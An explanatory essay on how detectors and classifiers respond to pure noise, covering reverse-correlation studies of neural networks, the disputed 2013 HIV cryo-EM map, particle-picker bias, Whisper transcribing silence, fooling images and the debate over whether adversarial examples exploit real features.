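Borji and Lin did the same with a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They fed it white noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. Most of the averages were easy to recognise as digits, and the resemblance began to appear after about 10,000 noise images. The network classified all of the averages correctly except the 8, which it labelled 2.

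False positive rates can vary widely between classes in one network. Of ten million white noise images, the network labelled 91.5% as 8 and only 326 as 1. The average of the images labelled 8 is the least informative of the ten, because it is close to the average of all the noise. When a detector accepts nearly everything, the few images it rejects show more clearly what affects its score.

Borji and Lin measured how much the averages capture by using them as templates. They gave each test digit the label of the template that had the largest dot product with it, and did the same with three other sets of templates. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

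| Templates, one per digit | Test digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training images | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier. Its noise averages did not look like digits to people, but they worked almost twice as well as the network's recognisable ones. Borji and Lin suggest that the recognisable averages may mean that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. The table gives a reason for caution, because how recognisable an average looks is a poor guide to how much of the classifier's behaviour it captures. The network's averages recover only a small part of what makes it 99.2% accurate.

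The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the averages from a million noise images did not resemble the classes, although when used as templates they labelled 23.7% of test images correctly, compared with 28.7% for the average training images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the averages from the best network, ResNet-152, labelled 0.18% correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. ResNet-152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. SqueezeNet put all million noise images in a single class, so it produced no averages for the other 999. The noise images given to these networks were 32 pixels wide, but the networks had been trained on images 224 pixels wide, which may explain some of the failure.

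Noise that already has some of the structure of real images can make a detector fire more often. Borji and Lin built such noise from random combinations of 250 patterns extracted from the training digits. The accuracy of the digit templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%, though the same approach lowered accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10. With samples from a barely trained generative model, about 100 images were enough to produce digit-like averages. The drawback is that these inputs contain some of the content being tested for, so the average can look like a digit partly because the samples do.

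When the noise has a grain, investigators can correct the average for it by least-squares regression. If each row of $X$ is one input and $y$ lists the detector's responses, the corrected estimate is proportional to

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Averaging fails for a detector that responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. Spike-triggered covariance, another method from neurophysiology, can still find the template by looking for directions in which the accepted inputs have unusual variance. Suppose a detector with template $w$ fires when $|w \cdot y| \geq 3\sigma$. The white noise it accepts has a variance of about $10.8\sigma^2$ along $w$ and $\sigma^2$ in every other direction, so the variance reveals the template even though the average is zero. Borji and Lin used only averages and left covariance for later work.

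### When random answers look significant

Reverse correlation can also produce false positives. Social psychologists often use a version with two phases. In the first phase, participants see pairs of faces overlaid with noise and repeatedly choose, for example, the one that looks more trustworthy. Researchers average the chosen noise across each group of participants to make one face per group. In the second phase, new participants rate these faces, and the researchers test whether the ratings differ.

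In *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, Cone, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the first-phase choices are random. The resulting faces should not differ meaningfully, but their ratings differed significantly far more often than the test's nominal error rate allows.

The problem is that the raters all see the same two pictures. Two averages of random noise always differ a little by chance, and one may happen to have a slightly upturned mouth. With enough raters, the test will detect that difference reliably, but the difference says nothing about the groups. Suppose the chance difference between two such faces has a standard deviation of $\tau$, measured in units of the spread among raters. With $n$ raters, a test at the 5% level then gives a false positive with probability of about

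$$2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2}}\right)\right].$$

The chance of this error rises with the number of raters. If $\tau$ is 0.3, it is 24% with 20 raters, 54% with 100 and 75% with 400. It is sounder to make a separate picture for each first-phase participant and treat those participants as the sample.

The same mistake is possible with neural networks. If an investigator asks a hundred people whether one noise average looks like a face, their agreement confirms only that this one does. The raters should also see unlabeled averages of the same number of randomly chosen noise patches.

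### The disputed HIV structure

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule and photograph them with an electron microscope. The copies lie at unknown angles in large, very noisy images called micrographs. A detector called a particle picker cuts out patches that seem to contain a copy. Other software then aligns the patches and combines them into a three-dimensional map.

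In 2013, Mao, Wang and colleagues published a map of the HIV envelope trimer, the spike that the virus uses to attach to human cells. They reported a resolution of about 6 ångströms, fine enough to show parts of a protein's internal structure, and their map showed a cavity at the spike's centre. Three papers published late that October contradicted the map, as Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work*. One came from the National Cancer Institute and two from a collaboration between the Scripps Research Institute and Weill Cornell Medical College. All three found similar structures with three helices and no central cavity, and some scientists called for Mao and colleagues to retract their paper. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) noted that the trimer is hard to image because it is so small and unstable.

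Critics also questioned whether the images contained any molecules. They mainly suspected that the map was a case of "Einstein from noise". The journal printed three critical letters and a reply in which Mao and colleagues defended the map. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reprints a recognisable Einstein made from only 1,000 images of white noise, while the HIV map used more than 100,000 images.

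Outsiders could test the suspicion because the data became public. EMPIAR's *HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer micrographs* (2013), deposited that August, contained ten pairs of micrographs. EMPIAR's *Low-contrast particle stack for HIV-1 Env gp160 precursor (MRC stack)* (2014), deposited the following February, added 124,478 picked particle images.

In *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, Heymann (2015) compared these particle images with noise. Any map will reappear if enough noise images are aligned to it. Real particle images should do better than the same number of noise images, and the difference should be clearest when there are few images. Heymann therefore aligned small sets of both kinds to the published map and compared the resolution of the results.

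Heymann measured resolution with Fourier shell correlation, which compares two maps at each level of detail. A value of 1 means the maps agree perfectly at that level, and 0 means they are unrelated. Heymann took the resolution to be the finest level at which the correlation between maps from two halves of the data was still 0.5.

The test worked on two undisputed structures, a large protein from a limpet and the shell of a virus that infects bacteria. For both, particle images gave much better resolution than the same number of noise images. Patches of empty background from the same micrographs behaved almost exactly like computer-generated noise.

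The HIV images did no better than noise, apart from a small advantage in sets of fewer than 100. Heymann suggested that this advantage arose because the microscope images were weaker at fine detail, while the generated noise was not. The direction of contrast wasn't visible in the images, so Heymann aligned them to both the published map and its negative. The results were the same. Noise alone also reproduced a correlation curve consistent with the claimed resolution of 6 ångströms. When Heymann aligned the HIV images using only detail coarser than 20 ångströms, the resulting map had a resolution of only 18 ångströms. If the images had contained real information at 6 ångströms, the map should have shown much finer detail than the 20-ångström limit used for alignment.

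These results mean the images can't be used as evidence for the map, but they do not prove that the images contain no protein. In Heymann's simulations of a small protein, images with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 also gave results very similar to those from pure noise, although they all contained the protein. The evidence that the published shape was wrong comes from the rival structures.

### Particle pickers on pure noise

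The HIV dispute centred on alignment, but a picker can introduce a false structure earlier, by selecting noise that resembles its template. Balanov and colleagues tested this with RELION, a standard program for sorting and reconstruction. They started it from random guesses so that any resemblance to a template had to come from the picks.

The first picker used ordinary template matching. It searched 1,000 micrographs of pure noise for matches to 20 views of a ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, and collected 200,000 patches. RELION sorted these patches into classes whose averages closely resembled the 20 views. When the templates were views of the enzyme beta-galactosidase instead, the averages resembled that enzyme. In a three-dimensional version, 20,000 blocks of noise produced a map that had a correlation of 0.9 with the template.

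Balanov and colleagues then tested Topaz, a widely used neural network that learns to pick particles from labelled examples and has no explicit template. They ran the pre-trained network on noise and kept every patch to which it gave a probability of at least 0.25. They lowered the threshold from the usual 0.5 to collect 200,000 patches in a reasonable time, and point out that users often lower it too when their images are noisy.

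The average of the Topaz picks had a faint round feature at its centre, while the average of randomly chosen patches was essentially zero. With 200,000 random patches, a typical pixel in the average would differ from zero by only about 0.2% of the noise's standard deviation, so even a faint feature is good evidence of selection. Averaging the picks made with a large set of ribosome templates produced a similar round pattern.

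Balanov and colleagues also split the noise micrographs into two halves, picked 100,000 patches from each half, and built a separate map from each set. The two Topaz maps agreed strongly, as did the two from template matching, which showed the largest effect. The two maps from random picks had a correlation near zero.

This experiment shows that the patches Topaz accepts share a structure. It does not measure the false positive rate in normal use, because the threshold was low and the noise was synthetic. A laboratory using the usual threshold might collect far fewer noise patches, though they would probably be closer to the patterns the network scores highest.

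Real micrographs usually contain some molecules, so Balanov and colleagues also tested simulated micrographs that each contained 200 views of the enzyme beta-galactosidase, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1/25. They searched these with templates of either the enzyme or the ribosome. They also retrained Topaz on one molecule or the other, using 20 micrographs with 200 examples each. The table compares the final maps with the enzyme's true structure.

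| Picker | Template or training data | Correlation with true structure | Resolution in pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching | Enzyme | 0.69 | 2.99 |
| Template matching | Ribosome | 0.59 | 4.65 |
| Topaz | Enzyme | 0.24 | 6.84 |
| Topaz | Ribosome | 0.08 | 17.08 |

Template matching accepted about 350 patches per micrograph. Each micrograph contained only 200 molecules, so at least 43% of the picks must have been wrong. With the ribosome templates, some class averages looked like the enzyme and others like the ribosome, and the final map was a mixture of the two.

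Training Topaz on the wrong molecule badly damaged the map, lowering its correlation from 0.24 to 0.08. The clear ribosome-like features in the class averages and the map are the evidence that the network produced a false ribosome. The drop in correlation alone does not show this, because a picker that missed most of the enzymes would also produce a poor map. Even the correctly trained network recovered the enzyme poorly at this noise level, with a correlation of only 0.24.

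Balanov and colleagues chose a ribosome as the template because it looks very different from beta-galactosidase, which makes the error easy to see. They warn that a template similar to the real molecule may be more dangerous in practice, because the result wouldn't surprise anyone.

### Why agreement between halves was no safeguard

Cryo-EM researchers call the comparison of independent halves the "gold standard". They usually assign alternate particle images to two sets, align each set separately from a very coarse starting map, and compare the results at every step. Heymann describes this as the repetition common to all science. The comparison protects against the software fitting fine detail to the noise in one set of images, because the other set contains different noise.

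A picker has the same bias in both halves of the data, so it adds the same pattern to both maps. The maps therefore agree more closely as the picks accumulate, just as two separate averages of accepted noise do. Splitting the data before picking does not prevent this. Balanov and colleagues split the micrographs first, and the maps still agreed because the same network had picked from both halves.

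Using a different picker for each half of the data would be a stronger test, but two pickers can be biased toward the same shape. Topaz, which learned from labelled examples, and the large set of ribosome templates, which were fixed images, both produced a round central feature from noise. Someone who compared only those two averages could have taken their resemblance as evidence that the feature was real.

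### Remedies in electron microscopy

Heymann's comparison with noise is a direct remedy, and a laboratory can run it on a small set of images before starting months of processing. To detect errors from a picker, the comparison should use noise that the same picker has accepted at the same threshold. Heymann used unselected noise, but the noise that a picker accepts already resembles its template.

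Another approach is to withhold information from the software and check whether the data supply it. Heymann's 20-ångström limit withheld fine detail. *Baited reconstruction with 2D template matching* (Lucas, Himes and Grigorieff, 2023) applies the idea to picking by leaving part of the molecule out of the template and looking for it in the map. In white noise, anything outside the template averages to zero, so a missing part that reappears must come from signal in the images. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, the template's pattern spreads a short way past its edge, so the missing part should extend beyond that distance.

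Balanov and colleagues discuss several further options:

- **Statistical thresholds.** The usual methods for controlling the false discovery rate assume a well-understood model of the noise. Knockoffs, which are synthetic variables that imitate the dependence in the data, may relax that assumption.
- **Picking without templates.** Some pickers look only for blobs of roughly the right size. Their errors should then look like blobs instead of like a particular molecule, but these pickers are likely to fail when the signal is very weak.
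- **No picking at all.** Some newer methods reconstruct the molecule directly from whole micrographs and treat the positions as unknown. Nothing selects patches, so selection cannot bias the map. The theory covers arbitrarily weak signals.

None of these replaces checking a map against other evidence. For the HIV trimer, that evidence came from laboratories that had independently prepared and imaged the protein.

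### Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

Speech recognisers can be tested in the same way, by playing them audio without speech. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the best-studied example. It writes a transcript one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains no words, the model can still write text that was common in its training data.

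In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on many kinds of non-speech sound. A small set of phrases recurred, including variants of "thanks for watching", which Whisper probably learned from video captions. These phrases are similar to the average of accepted noise because they show what the model tends to produce when the input contains no speech. Barański and colleagues listed the phrases and deleted them from later transcripts, which reduced errors. However, this can also delete a phrase that a speaker really said.

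Invented text also appears when the recording contains speech. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, transcribed recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions included harmful content such as violence or false associations. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses. The 1% rate is for ordinary recordings, so it cannot be compared directly with a rate for clips without speech.

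Whisper also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. By default, OpenAI's software discards a segment only if this probability is high and the model's confidence in the text is low. The software can therefore keep a stock phrase that the model produces with high confidence, even when the no-speech probability is high.

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the model's attention heads one at a time to find the source of the problem. These heads control which earlier information the model uses. Three of the 20 heads they examined accounted for more than 75% of the cases of invented text on a collection of city sounds. Retraining only those three on non-speech audio cut these cases by more than 80%, while the error rate on clear speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. The fault was therefore largely separate from the ability to recognise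 speech, at least for the sounds they tested.

### Why the type of noise matters

The result of a noise test can depend greatly on how coarse the noise is. Hamilton and colleagues tested retrained face detectors and human observers on noise whose coarseness they controlled with a filter on random waves. A narrow filter leaves only broad, smooth blobs, and a wide one leaves something close to white noise. Both the detectors and the people found the most faces at medium coarseness, and the peak for people came at a filter width of 16. For the detectors, the researchers counted any face reported with a confidence above 10%. A test with only the finest noise would have missed most of the detectors' false detections.

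Hamilton and colleagues offer two simple models of the peak. The first treats a face as a list of target strengths, one for each wave, and asks how likely random noise is to match them. For a wave with target strength $a$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and tolerance $\gamma^2$, the match has probability density

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2}{2(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

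This is largest when $\sigma^2 = a^2 - \gamma^2$, provided the target is stronger than the tolerance. Noise that is too weak cannot form the feature, and noise that is too strong usually overshoots it. Forming a face takes enough waves, but each one adds a condition that the noise has to meet, so too many make a match very unlikely.

The second model is closer to how people describe faces. It requires two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region, with no wrong feature in any region. If each type of feature appears at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per region, the probability of a face is

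$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}.$$

The factor $\lambda^4$ comes from the four features that must be present, and the exponential comes from the requirement that all other features be absent. The probability peaks at $\lambda = 1/4$, where it is about 1 in 14,000. At $\lambda = 1$, where the noise contains many features, it falls to about 1 in 9 million.

Both models predict a peak, so finding one does not show which is right, or whether either describes what the detectors compute. The detectors' training also matters. Before retraining, RetinaFace found few of the illusory faces in photographs of objects, with an average precision (a summary of detection quality) of 7.9% for its smaller version. Further training on human faces raised this to 9.8%, on animal faces to 16.7%, and on illusory faces themselves to 33.9%. The peak in noise therefore comes from detectors whose training had made them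 more likely to report faces, and an ordinary face detector might fire less often.

Even a linear detector's firing rate can depend on the grain of the noise. Suppose its template consists only of coarse waves, which make up a tenth of all the waves in the image. With a threshold of $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its score on white noise, the detector fires on 0.135% of white-noise patches. If all the noise is in those coarse waves, at the same total strength, the variance of the score is ten times as large and the detector fires on about 17% of patches. If the noise contains only the other nine tenths of the waves, the detector never fires. A detector that rarely fires on white noise may therefore still fire often on blurred or textured noise.

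The micrographs used to test Topaz have this limitation too. Unlike white noise, real micrographs have structured backgrounds, which include the edges of the carbon film that supports the sample. Scrambling the phases of real images gives more realistic noise, because it keeps the strength of every wave in the image but destroys the shapes. Patches of real background are better still, because they also contain the stains and edges that a detector will encounter in use. But investigators have to check that these patches are empty, and in very noisy images that may be as hard as the original detection problem.

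## Searching for the inputs that score highest

Feeding a detector random noise shows how often it fires by chance, but the highest-scoring inputs may be too rare to turn up that way. An investigator can search for them by starting from noise or a blank image and changing it step by step to raise the score. This can show that some inputs score high without containing the real content, but not how common such inputs are.

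The fastest method is gradient ascent. The gradient $\nabla s(x)$ lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the search repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla s(x)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. For a linear detector the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the search adds a multiple of the template to the starting noise. Moving a 50×50 patch of white noise $4.8\sigma$ along the template raises its score as much as picking the best of a million random patches would, yet changes the patch by less than a tenth of its length.

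Computing the gradient requires access to the detector's weights, but evolutionary search requires only its scores. It makes random changes to an image and keeps the ones that raise the score.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for images that a classifier would label with as much confidence as possible. They did this for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their evolutionary algorithm stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these, altered it at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the altered one scored higher.

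Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel started as random noise and mutated independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Users of a picture-breeding website had already made recognisable pictures with the indirect encoding, and the researchers hoped their search would do the same, but most of the images it found were unrecognisable.

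| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even with the direct encoding, the search found images that AlexNet assigned to 45 ImageNet classes with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence on the classes tested. AlexNet was typically less confident on real photographs. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, its median confidence was 86.7% on the validation photographs it classified correctly and 60.3% on all validation photographs.

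The patterned images contained some class information. People who knew the target class could often see why the network assigned it. For example, the "starfish" image had orange shapes on blue, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks respond more to parts and textures than to an object's overall arrangement.

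A fooling image that exploits only an accident of one network's weights should not fool a second network, so Nguyen and colleagues tested the patterned images on other networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. In the same test on digits, the networks agreed on 46% and were both at least 99% confident on 27%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about a fifth of the images. The search therefore exploits some properties that separately trained networks share and others that are specific to one network.

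Nguyen and colleagues also tried training a new network with the fooling images as an extra class. This failed on digits. After many rounds of searching and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the median confidence on newly evolved ones was still 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the "fooling" class. It had learned to detect the style of the image encoding rather than a lack of content.

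Their explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, including regions far from any training image. The ReLU theorem gives one reason confidence can be extreme there. They suggested discounting a classifier's confidence on uncommon images, as Meinke and Hein later did.

### How newer networks fare

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 (a much deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer). They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value in one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change only if the target class becomes more likely. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, before and after retraining with fooling images as an extra class. Each search had 50,000 tries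 per class, except that SPOOF had 150,000 against the retrained networks.

| Network | Direct encoding | Direct encoding, retrained | SPOOF | SPOOF, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 99.72% | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 2.60% | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 99.95% | 99.61% | 99.99% |

The newer designs are still easy to fool, and the transformer was the easiest. With only 8,000 tries per class, the direct encoding reached a median of 95% on ViT-B/16, compared with 26% on AlexNet. SPOOF changed 1% to 4% of the pixels in its images, leaving them almost entirely black. Retraining protected ResNet-50 from the direct encoding but not from SPOOF, so resistance to one search is weak evidence of resistance to others.

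Gupta and colleagues did not reproduce the earlier success of retraining on ImageNet. Their retrained AlexNet still gave the patterned images a median confidence of 84%, possibly because they fine-tuned an existing network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one.

When Borji and Lin gave ResNet-152 random noise, it never chose most of the ImageNet classes, but SPOOF fooled the related ResNet-50 for 96% of all classes. A detector can therefore have a negligible false positive rate on random noise and still be easy to fool for someone who can query it thousands of times.

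Researchers also use gradient ascent to picture what a neuron or class output detects, a practice called feature visualisation. Without further constraints, it works poorly on recent networks. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, name the class shown in each picture. CLIP was right on 6.7% of the pictures that a standard method made from ResNet-50 and 1.7% of those it made from the transformer ViT-L-16, compared with 65% to 69% of real photographs.

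Görgün and colleagues' own method raised both figures to about 67%. It makes the network's internal activations resemble those that real images of the class produce, instead of maximising the score. The pictures are much clearer, but some of that clarity comes from the real images, so a recognisable picture is weaker evidence about the detector. Görgün and colleagues raise a similar objection to searches that use a generative model to keep images realistic.

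### Whether a noise-like pattern can carry information

A detector can fire on a fooling image that looks like static to people. It may still be responding to real content, because a pattern can carry information that people cannot see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this argument about adversarial examples. These are real images with a small added change, usually invisible, that makes a classifier choose the wrong class. The change, or perturbation, looks like faint static on its own. The argument has four steps:

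1. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. Ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label on new images but that a tiny change can reverse.
3. Classifiers therefore rely on these patterns, and adversarial perturbations work by reversing them.
4. Separately trained networks learn similar patterns from the same kind of data, which is why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

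Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if

$$E[\,y\,f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

$$E\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

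A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels of independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pixel is $0.05\sigma$ brighter in one class and $0.05\sigma$ darker in the other. You can't tell the class from any single pixel, and the image looks like static. But the sum of the pixels divided by 100 has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a mean of $\pm 5\sigma$, so it identifies the class almost perfectly. Shifting every pixel by $0.1\sigma$ toward the other class reverses the classification, and this shift is as hard to see as the original difference.

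Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They took a training image of a dog, for example, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

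In one version of the experiment, each target class was random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so the target for all dogs, for instance, was "cat". Both versions used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
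| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the stricter test. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label every dog in the test set a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy means that the network often relied on the invisible patterns instead, and that these patterns also identify the class in ordinary photographs.

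This also supports the fourth step. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed targets. The original perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Leaks and bugs

One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. When the target class is random, a dog-like shape starts out unrelated to the new label. A perturbation towards "dog" can make an image slightly more dog-like, and a network could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images using only ten features known to withstand small changes. Its accuracy on normal images was 23.5% in the random version and 6.8% in the fixed version, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore explains part of the result in the random version and, as far as a linear classifier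 can detect, none of the result in the fixed version. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed version to address this concern.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, also objected that the definition of non-robust features is empty, because every dataset has them. Any robust feature can be altered so that it gives the same values on real images but different values on slightly changed ones. The altered feature is useful and non-robust, but reveals nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged a related problem, and pointed out that networks could not have learned to classify normal images from artificial features of that kind, so their case rests more on the experiment than on the definition.

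Nakkiran also produced perturbations that carry no usable information, by searching for ones that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way, still give the correct answer. The table compares these with standard perturbations on CIFAR-10, where both kinds are limited in total length.

| Measure | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
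| Fool a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after training on the perturbed ones | 33.2% | 2.8% |

Standard adversarial images and Nakkiran's both fool the original network almost every time, so its score can't be used to tell them apart. Training a new network on the standard images helps it classify real images correctly, but a network trained on Nakkiran's learned to give the visible shapes the wrong labels.

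Pure noise in the training data can cause the same fragility. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, using images with slight pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of them. Brightness alone separates the two classes by a wide margin, and the network was robust when training stopped early. When it was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changing pixel values by 0.01 reversed almost all of its classifications, although a simple linear rule would have withstood changes of 0.9.

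Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and they noted that networks did not learn useful features from training on the perturbations that failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates the two kinds, and calls examples that do not directly use features of the data "adversarial bugs". Auditors therefore need to test a suspicious pattern on new networks, because its effect on the original one does not show whether it is a feature or a bug.

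### When a few pixels are enough

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues removed pixels from images instead of adding adversarial perturbations. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 51 pixels, remained. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18, one of three designs they tested, and of four people who saw similar subsets.

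| Who classified | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Network trained on full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Network trained on full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| New networks trained on selected pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| New networks trained on random pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |
| People | Selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

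Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They take the success of the new networks as proof that the selected pixels carry real statistical information about the class.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The first network processed each complete image, including the test images, before selecting which pixels to keep, so the selection can reveal how it classified the image. A new network could score well by learning to infer the class from the selection. The random subsets avoid this problem, and their 51.3% score shows that scattered pixels carry a good deal of information, though far less than the selected subsets suggest.

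The subsets are also partly specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained on full images from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first network's subsets correctly. On ImageNet, some subsets were recognisable cues. The network relied on the plate and the table to classify a pizza, and on the sky to classify a traffic light.

Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations does not make it rely on recognisable content. Carter and colleagues found that small subsets of pixels that look meaningless were also enough for such a network to classify an image confidently.

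### Explanations by superposition

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data. Since 2025, several papers have looked for an explanation in how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $d_i$, it adds a false signal of $a_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$ to feature $j$. These signals are usually small because few features are active at once. But if 2,500 features each overlap a target feature's direction by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.01 raises the target by 2.5.

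Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that perturbations look like noise because they combine many otherwise unrelated features that overlap with the target. In small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks easier to fool. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, reduced superposition.

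The evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active latents in the last layer from 126 to 351, but a weaker attack raised it only to 128. Nobody has a way to change superposition in a real network and test whether its robustness changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

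The two explanations are compatible. Correlations in the data influence which features a network packs together, so separately trained networks may share some overlaps, and a perturbation that exploits those overlaps would transfer between them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the explanations more directly. In artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop all the weak features and only those, so it had fewer to pack together.

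The design of that experiment nearly guaranteed the result. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, and the allowed perturbation was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The network also had to reconstruct its input instead of predicting a label, so the experiment did not test whether the dropped features would have helped classification.

### Three senses of "genuine feature"

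Much of the dispute comes from using "genuine" in three senses. A pattern can predict the label on the data at hand, continue to predict it after the data change, or be recognisable to people. These properties can occur separately:

| Pattern | Predictive on this data | Predictive after a shift | Recognisable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran's perturbations | No | No | No |
| A faint texture from one hospital's scanner | Yes | No | No |
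| Water behind waterbirds | Yes | No | Yes |
| A faint texture of diseased tissue | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shape of a bird | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scanner and tissue textures are hypothetical, but *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images contain useful patterns that look like noise to people. A radiologist would not be able to tell by eye which of the two textures a detector was using.

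Whether a pattern is **predictive on this data** is the property to test when a detector may have memorised noise, or when the audit is of a dataset. The auditor isolates the pattern, trains a new network on it, and measures accuracy on unmodified images, as Ilyas and colleagues did. If the new network succeeds, the pattern is not noise, but it may still be a spurious cue. If the original detector helped to select the test inputs, as in the pixel experiment, the result is not independent of that detector.

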